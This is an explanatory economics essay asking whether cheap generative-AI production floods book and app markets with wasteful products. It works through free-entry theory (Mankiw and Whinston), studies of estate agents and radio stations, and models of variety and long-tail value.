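# Will cheap AI production flood markets with wasteful products?

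## What has become cheaper, and what would count as waste?

Generative AI, which produces text, images, music and code from written requests, has made many products far cheaper to create. A retired engineer can produce a book in a day, and someone who has never programmed can describe an app in ordinary language and have AI write the code, a practice known as vibe coding. As a result, the number of products on sale has risen steeply. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) reports that monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025. Amazon disputes growth on that scale but will not share its own figures (FlowingData, 2026). New App Store releases doubled in the first half of 2026 while downloads rose 2 percent, according to Mendes's *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (2026). Critics call much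 of this output "slop" and think it wasteful. Whether they are right depends on what the products cost, who bears the cost, and what buyers get.

One of the new apps is UnJumbl, a daily word game in which players look for words hidden in six scrambled letters. Its maker, an iPhone developer with about ten years' experience, describes the work in Digital Bunker's *Vibe Coding a Cross-Platform App*. The developer wrote one sentence about the idea, had Claude and ChatGPT expand it into a requirements document, and gave the document back to Claude without reading it. Claude then wrote roughly 8,000 lines of code, which the developer never read, and corrected its own errors in an automated loop. Within 24 hours the web version was online and the iPhone version was waiting for Apple's review, which took a few more days. The only new expense was $13 for a web address.

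The $13 doesn't cover everything that went into the app. The developer already paid for a server and Apple's developer membership, and had a folder of older apps from which Claude could copy good practices. The list of valid words had to be checked by hand and still contains a few oddities. The store screenshots, description, search keywords and icon together took longer than the programming.

### Six costs and who pays them

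A product's maker pays to create it, list it for sale, promote it and support it. The platform pays to check it, and buyers inspect it, which takes mostly time. AI has had very uneven effects on the money and time these six tasks take.

Creation cost, the one-off cost of making a product before the first sale, has fallen furthest. Bill Johns, a retired cybersecurity consultant in Maryland, made his first book, a 651-page one, with ChatGPT in two weeks for about $20, according to InternetUA's *70-річний пенсіонер випустив 445 книг за допомогою ChatGPT* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a report by the radio station WESA. He has now published 445 books and aims for ten a week. He says he works 8 to 12 hours a day, six or seven days a week, so at his target pace each book would take roughly five to eight hours. He told the New York Times that toiling over a book paragraph by paragraph "doesn't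 make economic sense", as quoted in Six Colors' *Unauthorized AI biographies are all over Amazon*.

Creation has several stages, though, and AI has sped up some much more than others. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Agents that write code alongside the programmer raised the number of lines written by 741 percent. Pull requests, which are bundles of changes submitted for review, rose by 65 percent and finished releases by only 20 percent, probably because people still review the code and launch the product. The paper estimates the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means that a great deal more code makes up for very little missing human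 work. The study is observational, and its data begin with the simple autocomplete tools of 2022, so the human share may well keep shrinking.

Listing a product was cheap before AI. Amazon prints a self-published book only when a customer orders it, so nobody has to pay for a stock of unsold copies, as Kaspersky's blog post *Into the rabbit hole* explains. Apple's developer membership costs $99 a year, according to Apple's *Account Help*, whether a developer lists one app or fifty. Amazon does limit new titles. It cut the limit to three a day in 2023, as Publishers Weekly reported at the time, and the current maximum is ten a week, the number Johns aims for. But the work of writing a book kept most people from listing one, and AI has greatly reduced that work.

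AI can write an advertisement, but the people who might read it have no more time than before. Tom's Guide's *I ‘vibe coded’ an app in a single weekend* calls coding the easy part and says that most projects stall when the maker has to find users. If thousands more makers look for users at once, promotion will probably become more expensive for each of them.

Support has become partly cheaper. An e-book needs hardly any, but an app needs repairs for as long as people use it, and a maker who has never read the code has to rely on the AI system for every one. In the word game UnJumbl, a feature sometimes submitted a word before the player had finished spelling it, and Claude needed several rounds of prompting to fix it. MacStories' *How Stu Maschwitz Vibe Coded His Way Into an App Rejection* says that Claude gets people with limited programming skills 90 percent of the way quickly and then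 "tortures you with the last 10%".

The same article describes how a platform checks apps. Apple's reviewers rejected Maschwitz's app, which estimated the user's blood alcohol level, under a rule against physical harm. He appealed, so Apple had to handle the app a second time, and it rejected the appeal although the App Store already carries similar apps. He then turned to another AI tool to make a web version. Each further attempt costs a maker less than it used to, but there is no reason to expect reviewers to do less work per attempt unless the platform automates it.

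Inspection by the buyer has changed least. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy around the gap between the cost of automating a task, which falls quickly, and the cost of verifying the result, which stays tied to human time. It points out that AI first caught on where a person can check the output in seconds, as with chat, images and short pieces of code. The same applies to shopping, where a buyer can judge a picture at a glance but needs hours to judge a history book and might need weeks to find the fault in an app. The paper also warns that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the two may share blind spots.

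Makers pay the cost that has fallen most, while other people pay for checking and inspecting, which cost almost as much as before.

### A market with a few sellers

Economists call offering a new product for sale *entry*. Under *free entry*, anyone may offer a product, and people keep doing so until the last entrant only breaks even. To see whether entry wastes anything, we can add up the gains and costs in a very small market.

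Suppose 100 people visit a town each year, and each wants one e-book guide to it and would pay up to $10. Guides sell for $6. Writing one costs the author $150 in time and expenses, and delivering extra copies costs nothing. With one guide on sale, the author takes in $600 and keeps $450. *Consumer surplus* is what buyers would be willing to pay minus what they do pay, which is $4 per visitor, or $400 in all. *Total welfare* is consumer surplus plus sellers' profits, net of all costs and of harm to others, and here it is $850.

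| Guides on sale | Copies sold per guide | Profit per author | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | $450 | $400 | $850 |
| Two, alike | 50 | $150 | $400 | $700 |
| Four, alike | 25 | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Two, the second written for walkers | 50 | $150 | $600 | $900 |

A second author notices the profit and writes a guide just like the first. The visitors split evenly, so $300 of sales passes from the first author to the second. No visitor is better off, and total welfare falls by the $150 the second author spent writing the guide. A third author would still make a profit, and a fourth would break even. A fifth would take in $120 against a cost of $150, so under free entry four authors enter the market.

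Suppose instead that half the visitors are walkers, and that the second author writes a guide with footpaths in it, worth $14 to a walker. The 50 walkers switch and gain an extra $4 each, or $200 in all. The guide cost $150 to write, so total welfare rises by $50. The first author still loses $300 of sales, as before, so we cannot tell from that loss whether the second guide benefited the town.

The example holds the price at $6, but competition between real rivals might lower it. A drop to $5 would move $100 from authors to visitors and leave total welfare unchanged, unless it also drew in people who had gone without a guide.

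It also leaves out the visitors' time. Suppose each visitor spends 20 cents' worth of time looking over each guide on the list. Every added guide then costs the 100 visitors $20 in total, and its author pays none of it. This is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that a decision brings to people who had no part in it. The walkers' guide still brings a gain of $30 at 20 cents a look, but no gain at 50 cents. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) formally models an externality of this kind and finds that, once buyers mind the clutter enough, cheaper AI production lowers total welfare even though prices fall. The model cannot settle how much buyers do mind, which has to be measured.

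### Lost sales and unsold products

Much of the alarm about AI-made products concerns the people who compete with them. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, reports that AI books on Amazon are coming at the expense of human authors' pay. This is a loss for those authors, possibly a serious one, but in the accounts above it is mainly a *transfer*, because money that readers used to pay one seller now goes to another. Waste uses up something, such as an afternoon, some electricity or a reader's patience, without giving anybody anything of equal value in return.

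A loss can be unfair or harmful even if it is a transfer. Total welfare counts a dollar the same whoever receives it, so it can't be used to judge whether a novelist's rent matters more than a pensioner's hobby income, and people may reasonably care about that. A transfer can also become a loss for buyers. If enough authors earn too little to go on writing, readers eventually miss books that they would gladly have paid for. Showing this would require evidence of how authors respond to falling pay, not just evidence that pay has fallen.

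Unsold products are also weak evidence of waste. Johns sold 821 copies in one holiday season for about $6,000, which is fewer than four copies per title even if only half of his 445 titles were on sale by then. A traditional publisher with those sales would be pulping unsold books, but Johns has no stock, so an unsold title wastes at most the few hours and dollars spent on it in production. Nobody knows beforehand which titles will sell, so some failures are unavoidable in finding the successes.

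Some makers also get something out of making that download counts don't measure. Platformer's *Vibe coding has escaped the terminal* describes how its writer built three apps in a month with a tool that costs $20 a month. The writer says only one does anything useful that the App Store didn't already offer, but found the process delightful. Johns buys a copy of each of his own books for his shelf, and the developer of UnJumbl wanted a game to play at home.

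Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had risen in most of the marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them, and a growing share of new apps never reached even a modest audience. The extra apps could be poor, or people could take a while to find good ones. The economists say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

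Sales don't prove value. An AI-generated biography of the activist Charlie Kirk became an Amazon bestseller after his assassination, and Amazon withdrew it only after dozens of reviews used words like "scam", according to Kaspersky. Buyers paid for the book they expected, and for many of them the consumer surplus on the book they got was presumably negative.

### Where the waste could be

That leaves three places to look for waste: the resources that go into making products, buyers' time and attention, and trust.

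The resources are mainly the maker's hours, plus computing power and the platform's review work. The value of an hour depends on what the maker would otherwise have done with it. Johns took up ChatGPT because he was bored in retirement, so society may lose little from his long days, but it loses a lot when a good programmer gives up paid work to make one more copy of a popular habit tracker. If the extra 200,000 or so e-books a month each took five hours, Johns's fastest pace, they would take roughly a million hours a month worldwide, about what 6,000 full-time workers, or one large company's staff, put in.

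A maker creates a product only once, but any number of people may have to spend attention looking past it. If 10,000 shoppers each spend five seconds on a listing, it takes up about 14 hours of their time, more than Johns spends writing a book. As products become cheaper to make, it becomes more likely that most of the resources a bad product wastes are the time of people who never buy it.

Trust suffers when buyers cannot see what they are paying for. In 2026 the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill found a biography of herself on Amazon, priced at $26.99 for 90 pages, by an author she could not trace. It described her coffee-making ritual, although her husband makes the coffee, and claimed knowledge of her childhood diary. The American Scholar's *Who Is Blake Whiting?* describes a nonexistent historian whose hardbacks sell for $28.99. The article's author, who writes on science and history,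 recognised reshuffled magazine features in them.

The money a deceived buyer pays is mostly a transfer to the seller, as in a theft. The waste comes from what people do to protect themselves. Shoppers spend time investigating authors, and platforms pay staff to find and remove fakes. Some readers stop buying from authors they haven't heard of, so honest first-time authors lose sales that would have benefited both sides. This last loss is the hardest to measure because there is no record of the purchases that didn't happen.

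## When does free entry bring in too many products?

Each of the four authors who wrote the same town guide made a sensible decision. Even the fourth could expect to earn back the $150 it cost to write the guide, and had no reason to mind that every sale came at the expense of the other three. Economists have usually presumed that free entry serves the public well. In *Free entry and social inefficiency*, Mankiw and Whinston (1986) worked out when it doesn't, and their result needs few assumptions about how sellers behave after they enter the market.

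### Sales gained and sales taken

Mankiw and Whinston model a market in two stages. First, many identical potential sellers decide whether to enter, and each entrant pays a creation cost K. Then the N entrants compete, and each sells q copies at a price P, with each copy costing c to deliver. They compare the number of sellers under free entry with the number an imaginary planner would choose to maximize total welfare. The planner can control how many sellers enter but not what they charge.

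They assume that total sales rise when a seller joins, that each existing seller nevertheless sells less than before, and that the price never drops below the cost of a copy. The fall in existing sellers' sales is what economists call *business stealing*. One more seller then changes total welfare by

*the newcomer's profit − (P − c) × the copies that existing sellers no longer sell.*

One more seller changes total welfare by W′(N) = π + N(P − c)q′(N), where π is profit per seller and q′(N), which is negative, is the resulting change in each existing seller's sales. The newcomer's profit counts every copy it sells, but buyers would have bought some of those copies from other sellers, who would have earned P − c on each. The second term subtracts that lost margin. Any fall in price moves money from sellers to buyers, so it cancels out.

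The second, identical town guide earned the newcomer a $150 profit but cost the first author $300 in sales, so welfare fell by $150.

At the number of sellers that is best for society, adding one more neither raises nor lowers welfare, so the newcomer's profit must equal the margin that other sellers lose. That profit is still above zero. Under free entry, sellers keep entering until profit reaches zero, so the market ends up with too many.

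The bias disappears if the price equals the cost of a copy, because existing sellers then lose no profit when a newcomer takes a sale. It also disappears if newcomers take no sales from existing sellers. Neither condition fits digital goods well. An e-book or app costs almost nothing to deliver, so an existing seller loses nearly the whole price of each sale a newcomer takes.

Free entry can also bring in too few sellers, because sellers come in whole numbers. Suppose a guide cost $700 to write. The 100 visitors would value it at $1,000 in all, but at $6 a copy its author would take in only $600, so the town would have no guide. Mankiw and Whinston prove that when products are identical, this shortfall is never more than one seller.

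### Value that the seller can't collect

The result changes once products differ. Buyers may gain from a new kind of product, and the seller collects only part of that gain, because most buyers would have paid more than the price. Mankiw and Whinston add this uncollected value to the sum. Readers of the walkers' guide gained an extra $200 of value, so the sum becomes 150 − 300 + 200, and the guide raised welfare by $50.

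Free entry brings in too few products if the uncollected value is large enough. Suppose 20 of the town's visitors are birdwatchers, who would value a guide to the marshes at $22 and an ordinary guide at $10. The marsh guide would cost $150 to write but bring in only $120 at $6 a copy, so nobody writes it. Yet the birdwatchers would gain $240 in total from having it instead of an ordinary guide, $90 more than it costs to write. The author could charge more than $6, but readers generally differ in how much they want a book, and a single price leaves much of the value with those who want it most.

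Michael Spence (1976) and Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz (1977) had already shown that entry can be too low in markets where many sellers each offer a slightly different product. In Spence's model, the benefit of variety always outweighs business stealing, but this result depends on the assumptions about buyers' tastes and how sellers respond to one another. Mankiw and Whinston give an example with different tastes in which business stealing always outweighs the benefit of variety. They also report that Koenker and Perry (1981) kept Spence's assumptions about tastes, changed those about sellers' behaviour, and found too much entry in some cases.

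Theory alone therefore can't settle whether a market has too many products, but it does show that we should look at where a new product's users come from. A hundredth habit tracker that does what the other 99 do takes nearly all its users from them, while a marsh guide may serve people whom no existing book served. Lower creation costs encourage both kinds of product. If AI cut the cost of the marsh guide from $150 to $100, its author would earn $20 and the town would gain $140. The same fall in cost would also bring in more near-copies of the ordinary guide.

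### Cheaper creation and identical products

The case least favourable to entry is one in which all products are identical and variety is worth nothing. It shows how the number of copies and the waste from them change as creation gets cheaper. Mankiw and Whinston analyse this case for *Cournot competition*, in which each seller decides how many units to bring to market and the price adjusts until all of them sell.

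Suppose demand is a straight line, so that the price is a − bQ when buyers take Q copies in all. Economists have long known what happens with N sellers: each sells (a − c)/(b(N + 1)) copies and earns (a − c)/(N + 1) on each one. Write S for (a − c)²/b, which measures the size of the market. Each seller then earns S/(N + 1)² before paying K. Under free entry, people enter until this equals K, which happens at

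*N = √(S/K) − 1.*

Total welfare is (S/2)(1 − 1/(N + 1)²) − NK. Its first part is what buyers and sellers gain from trade, which approaches S/2 as competition pushes the price down to c, and NK is what all the sellers spend on creation. One more seller adds about S/(N + 1)³ to the gains from trade, so the best number is

*N = (S/K)^(1/3) − 1.*

With N sellers in the market, each earns S/(N + 1)² but adds only S/(N + 1)³ in new value, which is 1/(N + 1) of its earnings. That share is about a tenth with nine sellers and about a hundredth with 99. The table sets S at 1, so the largest possible gain from trade is 0.5.

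| Creation cost K | Sellers under free entry | Best number of sellers | Total spent on creation under free entry | Welfare lost to excess entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 3.6 | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| 0.0001 | 99 | 20.5 | 0.0099 | 0.007 |
| 0.000001 | 999 | 99 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |

When the cost of creating a product, K, falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the number of surplus sellers rises from about five to nearly 80, yet the welfare lost to them falls by four-fifths. There are 11 times as many products, but each costs a hundredth as much to create, so total spending on creation falls by almost nine-tenths. Buyers also pay a price closer to the cost of a copy. Mankiw and Whinston prove more generally that if the price approaches the cost of a copy as the number of sellers grows, the welfare lost to excess entry shrinks towards zero along with K.

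The number of near-identical products can therefore rise steeply while the waste from making them falls, because each one now costs so little to make. A rise in the number of apps or e-books doesn't show that waste has risen in proportion.

The calculation leaves out what each product costs buyers and the platform, which need not fall with K. Suppose this cost is 0.001 per product. The total would be 0.009 with nine sellers, which is small compared with the cost of creation, but 0.099 with 99 sellers, about 14 times the loss in the table. With 999 sellers it would exceed all the possible gains from trade. The third case is unrealistic, since no shopper looks at 999 versions of the same thing, but it shows how quickly the cost of finding products can overtake the cost of making them as the number of sellers grows.

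K also includes everything a seller must spend to compete. If AI makes an app almost free to write but its maker still has to spend $2,000 to find users, K is a little over $2,000.

### When prices don't fall

The reassuring trend in the table depends most of all on prices falling as sellers multiply. In the town, the price of a guide stayed at $6 however many authors there were. If the cost of writing a guide falls from $150 to $1.50, visitors still spend $600 a year on guides, so authors enter until there are 400 identical guides, each selling a quarter of a copy on average. The authors still spend $600 in total on writing. Welfare stays at $400, as it was with four authors, although a single guide at the new cost would give $998.50. The whole saving from cheaper writing goes into duplicate guides, so the loss from excess entry grows from $450 to almost $600.

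Mankiw and Whinston give a similar example. If the sellers in the straight-line market act as a cartel and hold the price at its most profitable level, free entry destroys half of the potential gains from trade as K approaches zero. If instead two sellers of the same thing would undercut each other down to the cost of a copy, neither could earn back K, so only one enters and charges the monopoly price. The market then has one seller too few, and the loss approaches a quarter of the potential gains.

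American estate agents come close to the fixed-price case. They typically charge 6 percent of the sale price, though an expensive house takes little more work to sell than a cheap one. Hsieh and Moretti (2002) used this rigid fee to test the theory in *Can Free Entry be Inefficient?* When land in a city becomes more expensive, total commissions rise, and if it is easy to become an agent, newcomers should enter until each agent earns no more than before. Hsieh and Moretti found that as land prices rose across American cities, the share of people working as agents grew, each agent sold fewer houses per hour of work, and agents' real wages didn't change.

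*The Tragedy of the Commission* (Hsieh 2005), a public comment to the US Department of Justice, uses two cities to illustrate the finding, which covers 282 metropolitan areas. In 1980 a house cost about $100,000 in both Boston and Minneapolis, and an agent sold about six a year in Boston and seven in Minneapolis. By 1990 the price had doubled in Boston and hadn't changed in Minneapolis. The average agent sold 3.3 houses that year in Boston and 6.6 in Minneapolis. At a 6 percent commission, that comes to $39,600 per agent in each city.

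The extra agents spent their time winning clients from one another, through cold calls, notepads printed with the agent's picture and free pumpkins. Hsieh and Moretti estimated the waste in 1990 at $8.2 billion, about half of agents' earnings that year, using Athens, Georgia, as the benchmark for how many agents a city needs. If Athens had too many agents, the true waste was larger, and if agents in expensive cities gave better service, it was smaller. They couldn't fully rule out better service, but they found that buyers in cities with rising prices spent only slightly longer searching.

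In the lecture note *Applied Competitive Analysis*, the economist David Autor explains that house sellers pay the same total commission whether a city has a thousand agents or two thousand, so the fees that newcomers earn are a transfer from established agents. The waste is the other work, or the leisure, that the newcomers gave up. Competition would most naturally help customers by lowering prices, but the commission is fixed, so agents compete by spending time instead.

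Some AI-made products may be in a similar position. The 90-page biography of Kashmir Hill was priced at $26.99, so a large supply of cheaply made books doesn't necessarily bring the price of each one near its cost. Makers of apps also have good reason to move their effort from programming into promotion. How much of that effort they waste depends on whether buyers learn about something they would like or merely switch between apps that do the same thing.

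An entry fee could in principle correct the bias, and Mankiw and Whinston mention a licence fee as one option. But the right fee depends on how much new products duplicate old ones. Economists have rarely measured this, and they have tried hardest to do so for radio.

### Radio and the value of a free product

Commercial radio stations resemble free apps in that their audience pays nothing and advertisers pay to reach it. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (Berry and Waldfogel, 1999) was the first attempt to measure excess entry in an actual industry, using data from 135 American cities. Berry and Waldfogel treated stations as firms that attract listeners and sell advertisers access to them, which required three estimates.

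They first estimated how much listening rises when a city has more stations. They used differences in population to isolate the effect of the stations themselves, since there may be more stations in cities where people already like radio. Then they estimated how much the price of reaching a listener falls as listening grows. The cost of running a station isn't public, so they inferred it from the number of stations on air, assuming that every existing station at least breaks even and that one more would lose money.

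New stations mostly took listeners from existing ones. The economist Glenn Ellison, discussing the study in a 2022 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare, points out that this is visible in the raw data. In cities with 45 stations, about 16 percent of people were listening at a typical moment, compared with 14 percent in cities with 15 stations. Ellison reports that the best number of stations across all 135 cities came to 649, while 2,509 were on air. Cutting the number to 649 would reduce listening from 12.9 to 9.3 percent of the population and the cost of running stations from $5 billion to $1 billion a year. Berry and Waldfogel put the loss to stations and advertisers from free entry at 45 percent of the industry's revenue.

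Ellison objects that the model ruled out too few stations from the start, so the data could only be used to estimate the size of the excess. The model treats every listener as equally valuable to every advertiser, which makes listeners an identical good, and Mankiw and Whinston had already proved that free entry brings in too many firms when goods are identical.

A later paper, *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2015), relaxed this assumption. It sorted the stations in 163 American markets in 2001 into ten formats, such as country, rock, religious and Spanish-language, and allowed a new rock station to take more listeners from other rock stations than from a religious one. It found that a planner who counted only the benefits to stations and advertisers would close 50 to 60 percent of stations in most formats. The figure was 20 percent or less for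 oldies and current hits, but markets typically had at most one station in each of those formats. With the older kind of model and the same data, the planner would close 74 percent of all stations.

The estimated surplus was thus about half in the model that allowed for differences between stations, down from about three-quarters in the other. Berry and colleagues warn that the two models differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole drop to variety. They also found signs of overspending on quality. In 80 percent of the markets with a high-quality mainstream station, stations and advertisers together would gain if one such station switched to cheaper, lower-quality broadcasting.

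These figures leave out the value of radio to listeners, which is hard to measure because they don't pay for it. Berry and Waldfogel calculated that free entry would produce the right number of stations if an extra hour of listening were worth about three times as much to the listener as to advertisers. Ellison puts that at about 13.5 cents an hour, compared with the 4.2 cents advertisers paid, and thinks it is a modest amount.

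Berry and colleagues similarly calculated that closing the surplus stations would save stations and advertisers $1.8 billion a year but lose 6.02 million listeners. The closures would be a mistake only if each lost listener valued radio at $299 a year or more. A basic subscription to satellite radio, a premium product, cost about $174 a year in 2013, so they concluded that ordinary radio was probably worth far less than $299 to a listener and that there were too many stations.

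But that comparison is flawed because the audience data give the average number of people listening at any moment between 6 a.m. and midnight. One lost "listener" therefore represents 18 hours of listening a day, shared among several people. That is 6,570 hours a year, so $299 comes to about 4.6 cents an hour. A satellite subscriber who listens for two hours a day pays about 24 cents an hour. Most people never subscribed, so 24 cents isn't the average value of an hour of radio. But the closures would do more harm than good if the people who stopped listening valued an hour of free radio at more than about 5 cents. This still leaves out the loss to people who would keep listening, but to a station they like less.

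Closing fewer stations could still produce a net gain. Berry and colleagues assumed the value of listening at which the full set of closures just breaks even, then calculated the effect of closing one rock station in New York. Listeners would lose $5.3 million a year, while stations and advertisers would gain $6.4 million.

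## Can a flood of mostly poor products still benefit buyers?

The theory of excess entry assumes that sellers know what their products will be worth to buyers, but makers of books, songs and apps usually don't. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) quote the screenwriter William Goldman's remark about the film business that "nobody knows anything". They also cite reports that about one new film in ten succeeds commercially, with similar figures for books and music.

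Suppose one new book in 100 becomes a favourite, the other 99 sell almost nothing, and nobody can tell beforehand which will succeed. If a favourite earns its author $5,000, a new book earns $50 on average. Few people who know the odds will spend $150 writing one, but many will spend $1.50. At the lower cost, readers get favourites that would otherwise not exist, along with 99 failures for each one. Economists call the gain from these extra favourites the *random long tail*.

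Buyers gain from cheaper writing only because authors can't predict which books will succeed. If they could, they would already have written those books at $150 each and skipped the rest, so cheaper writing would only add books that few people want.

### What listeners gained from cheap music

Music became much cheaper to record, promote and distribute long before generative AI. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell steeply after 1999, yet the number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008. Aguiar and Waldfogel studied how much listeners gained from the extra songs, and how much of that gain came from unpredictability.

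They inferred each song's appeal from its share of 2011 digital song sales in the United States, Canada and 15 European countries. They then tried to predict the appeal of new American songs from what a record label would know before release, such as the artist's past sales, genre and country of origin. The forecast explained only about a third of the variation in the songs' actual popularity.

To imitate a market in which releasing music was still expensive, they removed two-thirds of the new 2011 songs, about 90,000, from those on sale. When they removed the worst-selling songs, as labels with perfect foresight would have done, listeners lost $0.51 million. When they instead removed the songs that had looked least promising, some of which had become hits, listeners lost $10.09 million, nearly 20 times as much.

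Both sums are small because more than two million older songs stayed on sale in the calculation. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that all the extra songs released since about 2000 were worth roughly $43 million to American listeners in 2011, when recorded music brought in about $7 billion. They trust the ratio between the two losses more than the dollar amounts. The ratio hardly changes with assumptions about how similar songs are, but it depends on how well labels can predict which songs will succeed. If the forecast had explained 43 percent of the variation instead of 32, the ratio would have fallen from nearly 20 to about 7.6.

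Cheap recording let more musicians release songs, but people still wrote the songs. AI does part of the creative work, so the new products may be worse on average than the old ones, or more similar to each other.

### When average quality falls

*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary sets of products. The first has 200,000 products whose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds score between −1 and 1. The second has a million products with the same spread but an average of −0.5. The table shows what these numbers imply for products at different ranks.

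| Product | Quality among 200,000 | Quality among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Best (typical value) | 4.50 | 4.33 |
| 200th best | 3.09 | 3.04 |
| 740th best | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| 10,000th best | 1.64 | 1.83 |
| 50,000th best | 0.67 | 1.14 |
| Middle of the list | 0 | −0.5 |

The 10,000th-best product is in the top 5 percent of the smaller set, 1.64 above the average of 0. In the larger set it is in the top 1 percent, 2.33 above the average of −0.5, so it scores 1.83 instead of 1.64. The 200th-best product gets slightly worse, because making five times as many attempts raises its score by only 0.45 while the average drops by 0.5.

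The numbers Reimers and Waldfogel state for their example imply that the 200th-best product gets slightly worse, although their figure shows it improving. Random draws from those numbers would produce an improvement only about one time in 25. In this example, buyers who want only the very best products therefore lose a little, while those who shop further down the list gain. Reimers and Waldfogel's data on real e-books show a similar pattern, in which the top 200 new titles in a category each month did not improve but the titles below them clearly did.

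Buyers gain more from better middling products in some markets than in others. In Aguiar and Waldfogel's data, songs outside the 100,000 most popular accounted for less than 5 percent of sales. For books, they cite an estimate of about 40 percent in 2000, so readers probably have more to gain than listeners.

The example also assumes that the million products replace the original 200,000. If people keep making the old kind of product and 800,000 weaker ones are added, the best can't get worse. If the added products average −0.625, the average of the whole set is still −0.5, but the quality of the 200th-best product rises from 3.09 to about 3.19. Whether the top of the market declines therefore depends largely on whether cheap products drive out good ones.

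The spread of quality among the new products matters even more than their average quality. About 9,300 of the 800,000 newcomers would score above 1.64, the level that the 10,000 best old products reached. If AI made its products more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, only two or three would score that high, and the flood would have almost no random long tail.

Some evidence suggests that AI does flatten quality in this way. In an experiment with professional illustrators, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, found that AI sped up the early stages of a picture but made further effort much less rewarding. Many of the illustrators chose to save time and accept a worse final picture. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) studied launches on Product Hunt, where users vote on new products. AI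 brought in many more people working alone, but their number of top-ranked products didn't rise in proportion. Votes at launch are an early guess about quality, though, and today's AI systems are more capable than those the illustrators used, so the best work people can make with AI may be improving.

### Putting a value on variety

To estimate what buyers gain from a longer list of products, economists often use the *logit model*. It assumes that a product is worth its general quality, written δ, plus a random amount that reflects the taste of the individual buyer. Each buyer picks whichever option has the highest total, and buying nothing is one of the options. Apart from a constant, the average value of the best option is

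*ln(1 + Σe^δ),*

where Σ adds up e^δ for every product on sale and the 1 stands for buying nothing. Dividing the result by a measure of how strongly buyers respond to price converts it into dollars of consumer surplus.

For the two imaginary sets of products, the sum is about 330,000 before the flood and a million after it. Consumer surplus rises 9 percent, from 12.7 to 13.8, even though the best products are slightly worse.

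Much of that gain comes from unremarkable products. In the formula, 33 products with a quality of −0.5 count for as much as one with a quality of 3, which only about one in 4,300 of the million products reaches. The products scoring below 0 add 309,000 to the sum, almost as much as the 200,000 original products add in total.

This happens because the model draws a new random taste for every buyer and every product, as if each product might suit somebody in a way that no other does. That is reasonable for a first guide to the marshes but not for a fourth copy of the ordinary town guide. Even when the products are identical, the formula adds about 2.3 to consumer surplus every time their number grows tenfold. Ackerberg and Rysman (2002), in *Unobserved Product Differentiation in Discrete Choice Models*, criticised logit models for building in this assumption and proposed adding a term that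 lets products crowd one another, so that each new one may be worth less than the last.

Baker and George (2026), in *Demand Estimation with Variable Choice Sets*, show how much correcting for crowding can matter. They studied Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that older Americans can choose instead of the government's standard insurance. Regulators had required each insurer's plans to differ meaningfully because near-identical plans confused people. After regulators dropped the rule for 2019, the number of plans open to a typical person roughly doubled in six years. An estimate that ignored crowding overstated the gain to buyers in 2024 by 43 percent and implied that buyers had not lost in any market. With crowding included, buyers still gained in most places, but they lost in 2 percent of markets, mainly those with the most plans. Baker and George consider the direction of the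 effect clear but are uncertain about its size.

Aguiar and Waldfogel, and Reimers and Waldfogel, use a *nested logit* model, in which a setting between 0 and 1 represents how easily buyers substitute one product for another. A higher setting reduces the value of additional similar products, but never to zero. Comparing 2025 with and without AI books, Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the books raise consumer surplus by 9.8 percent at a setting of 0.25 and by 3.2 percent at 0.75. The choice of comparison affects the estimate even more. In an earlier version of the study, they compared whole eras of publishing and estimated gains of 21 to 53 percent.

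The formula also assumes that buyers consider all million products without any effort. If a buyer looks at 20 products picked at random, the flood is harmful, because the 20 are worse on average than before and the expected value of the best choice among them falls from about 3.5 to 3.0. Online shops don't show products at random, so buyers' actual gain depends on how well rankings and reviews bring the better ones to the top.

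Bhattacharya and Martin (2026) prove in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* that economists can work out how a price change affects buyers without knowing which products each buyer considered. *Exogenous Consideration and Extended Random Utility* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for logit-type models. In sales figures, a product that someone never noticed looks the same as one they dislike, and a change in the price of either doesn't affect them.

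Both results require that the change in question doesn't affect which products people consider. Bhattacharya and Martin give the example of a family that has already visited a few private schools and won't look at others if fees rise. A flood of new products can change what people consider by pushing an old favourite off the first page of search results. A buyer who would have chosen that product then loses something, but a formula that assumes everyone sees every product shows only a gain.

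### Wants too small for paid human work

The strongest argument for the extra variety is that it includes products that would never have existed at the old cost. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) argues that people want more content than human makers can supply. There is already more than anyone could read or watch, but each person would also enjoy some very specific things whose audience is too small to pay for the work. An ordinary video of someone dancing has little value to most people, but it may delight a family if the dancer looks like one of them. AI can make such a video for almost nothing.

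The marsh guide is such a product. When it would have cost $150 to create, nobody wrote it, because 20 birdwatchers paying $6 each would not have covered the cost. At $1.50 it is worth writing, and so is a guide for five stamp collectors. Neither needs to be a hit, so this gain doesn't depend on the random long tail.

Kommers and colleagues add that critics have often been wrong about cheap culture. In 1939 Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's paintings and the songs of Tin Pan Alley, New York's commercial music industry, as kitsch. Rockwell now has his own museum, and people call the songs the Great American Songbook. This is a good reason to distrust confident judgments of taste, but weak evidence about any particular flood of products, since most of the kitsch of 1939 never gained similar recognition.

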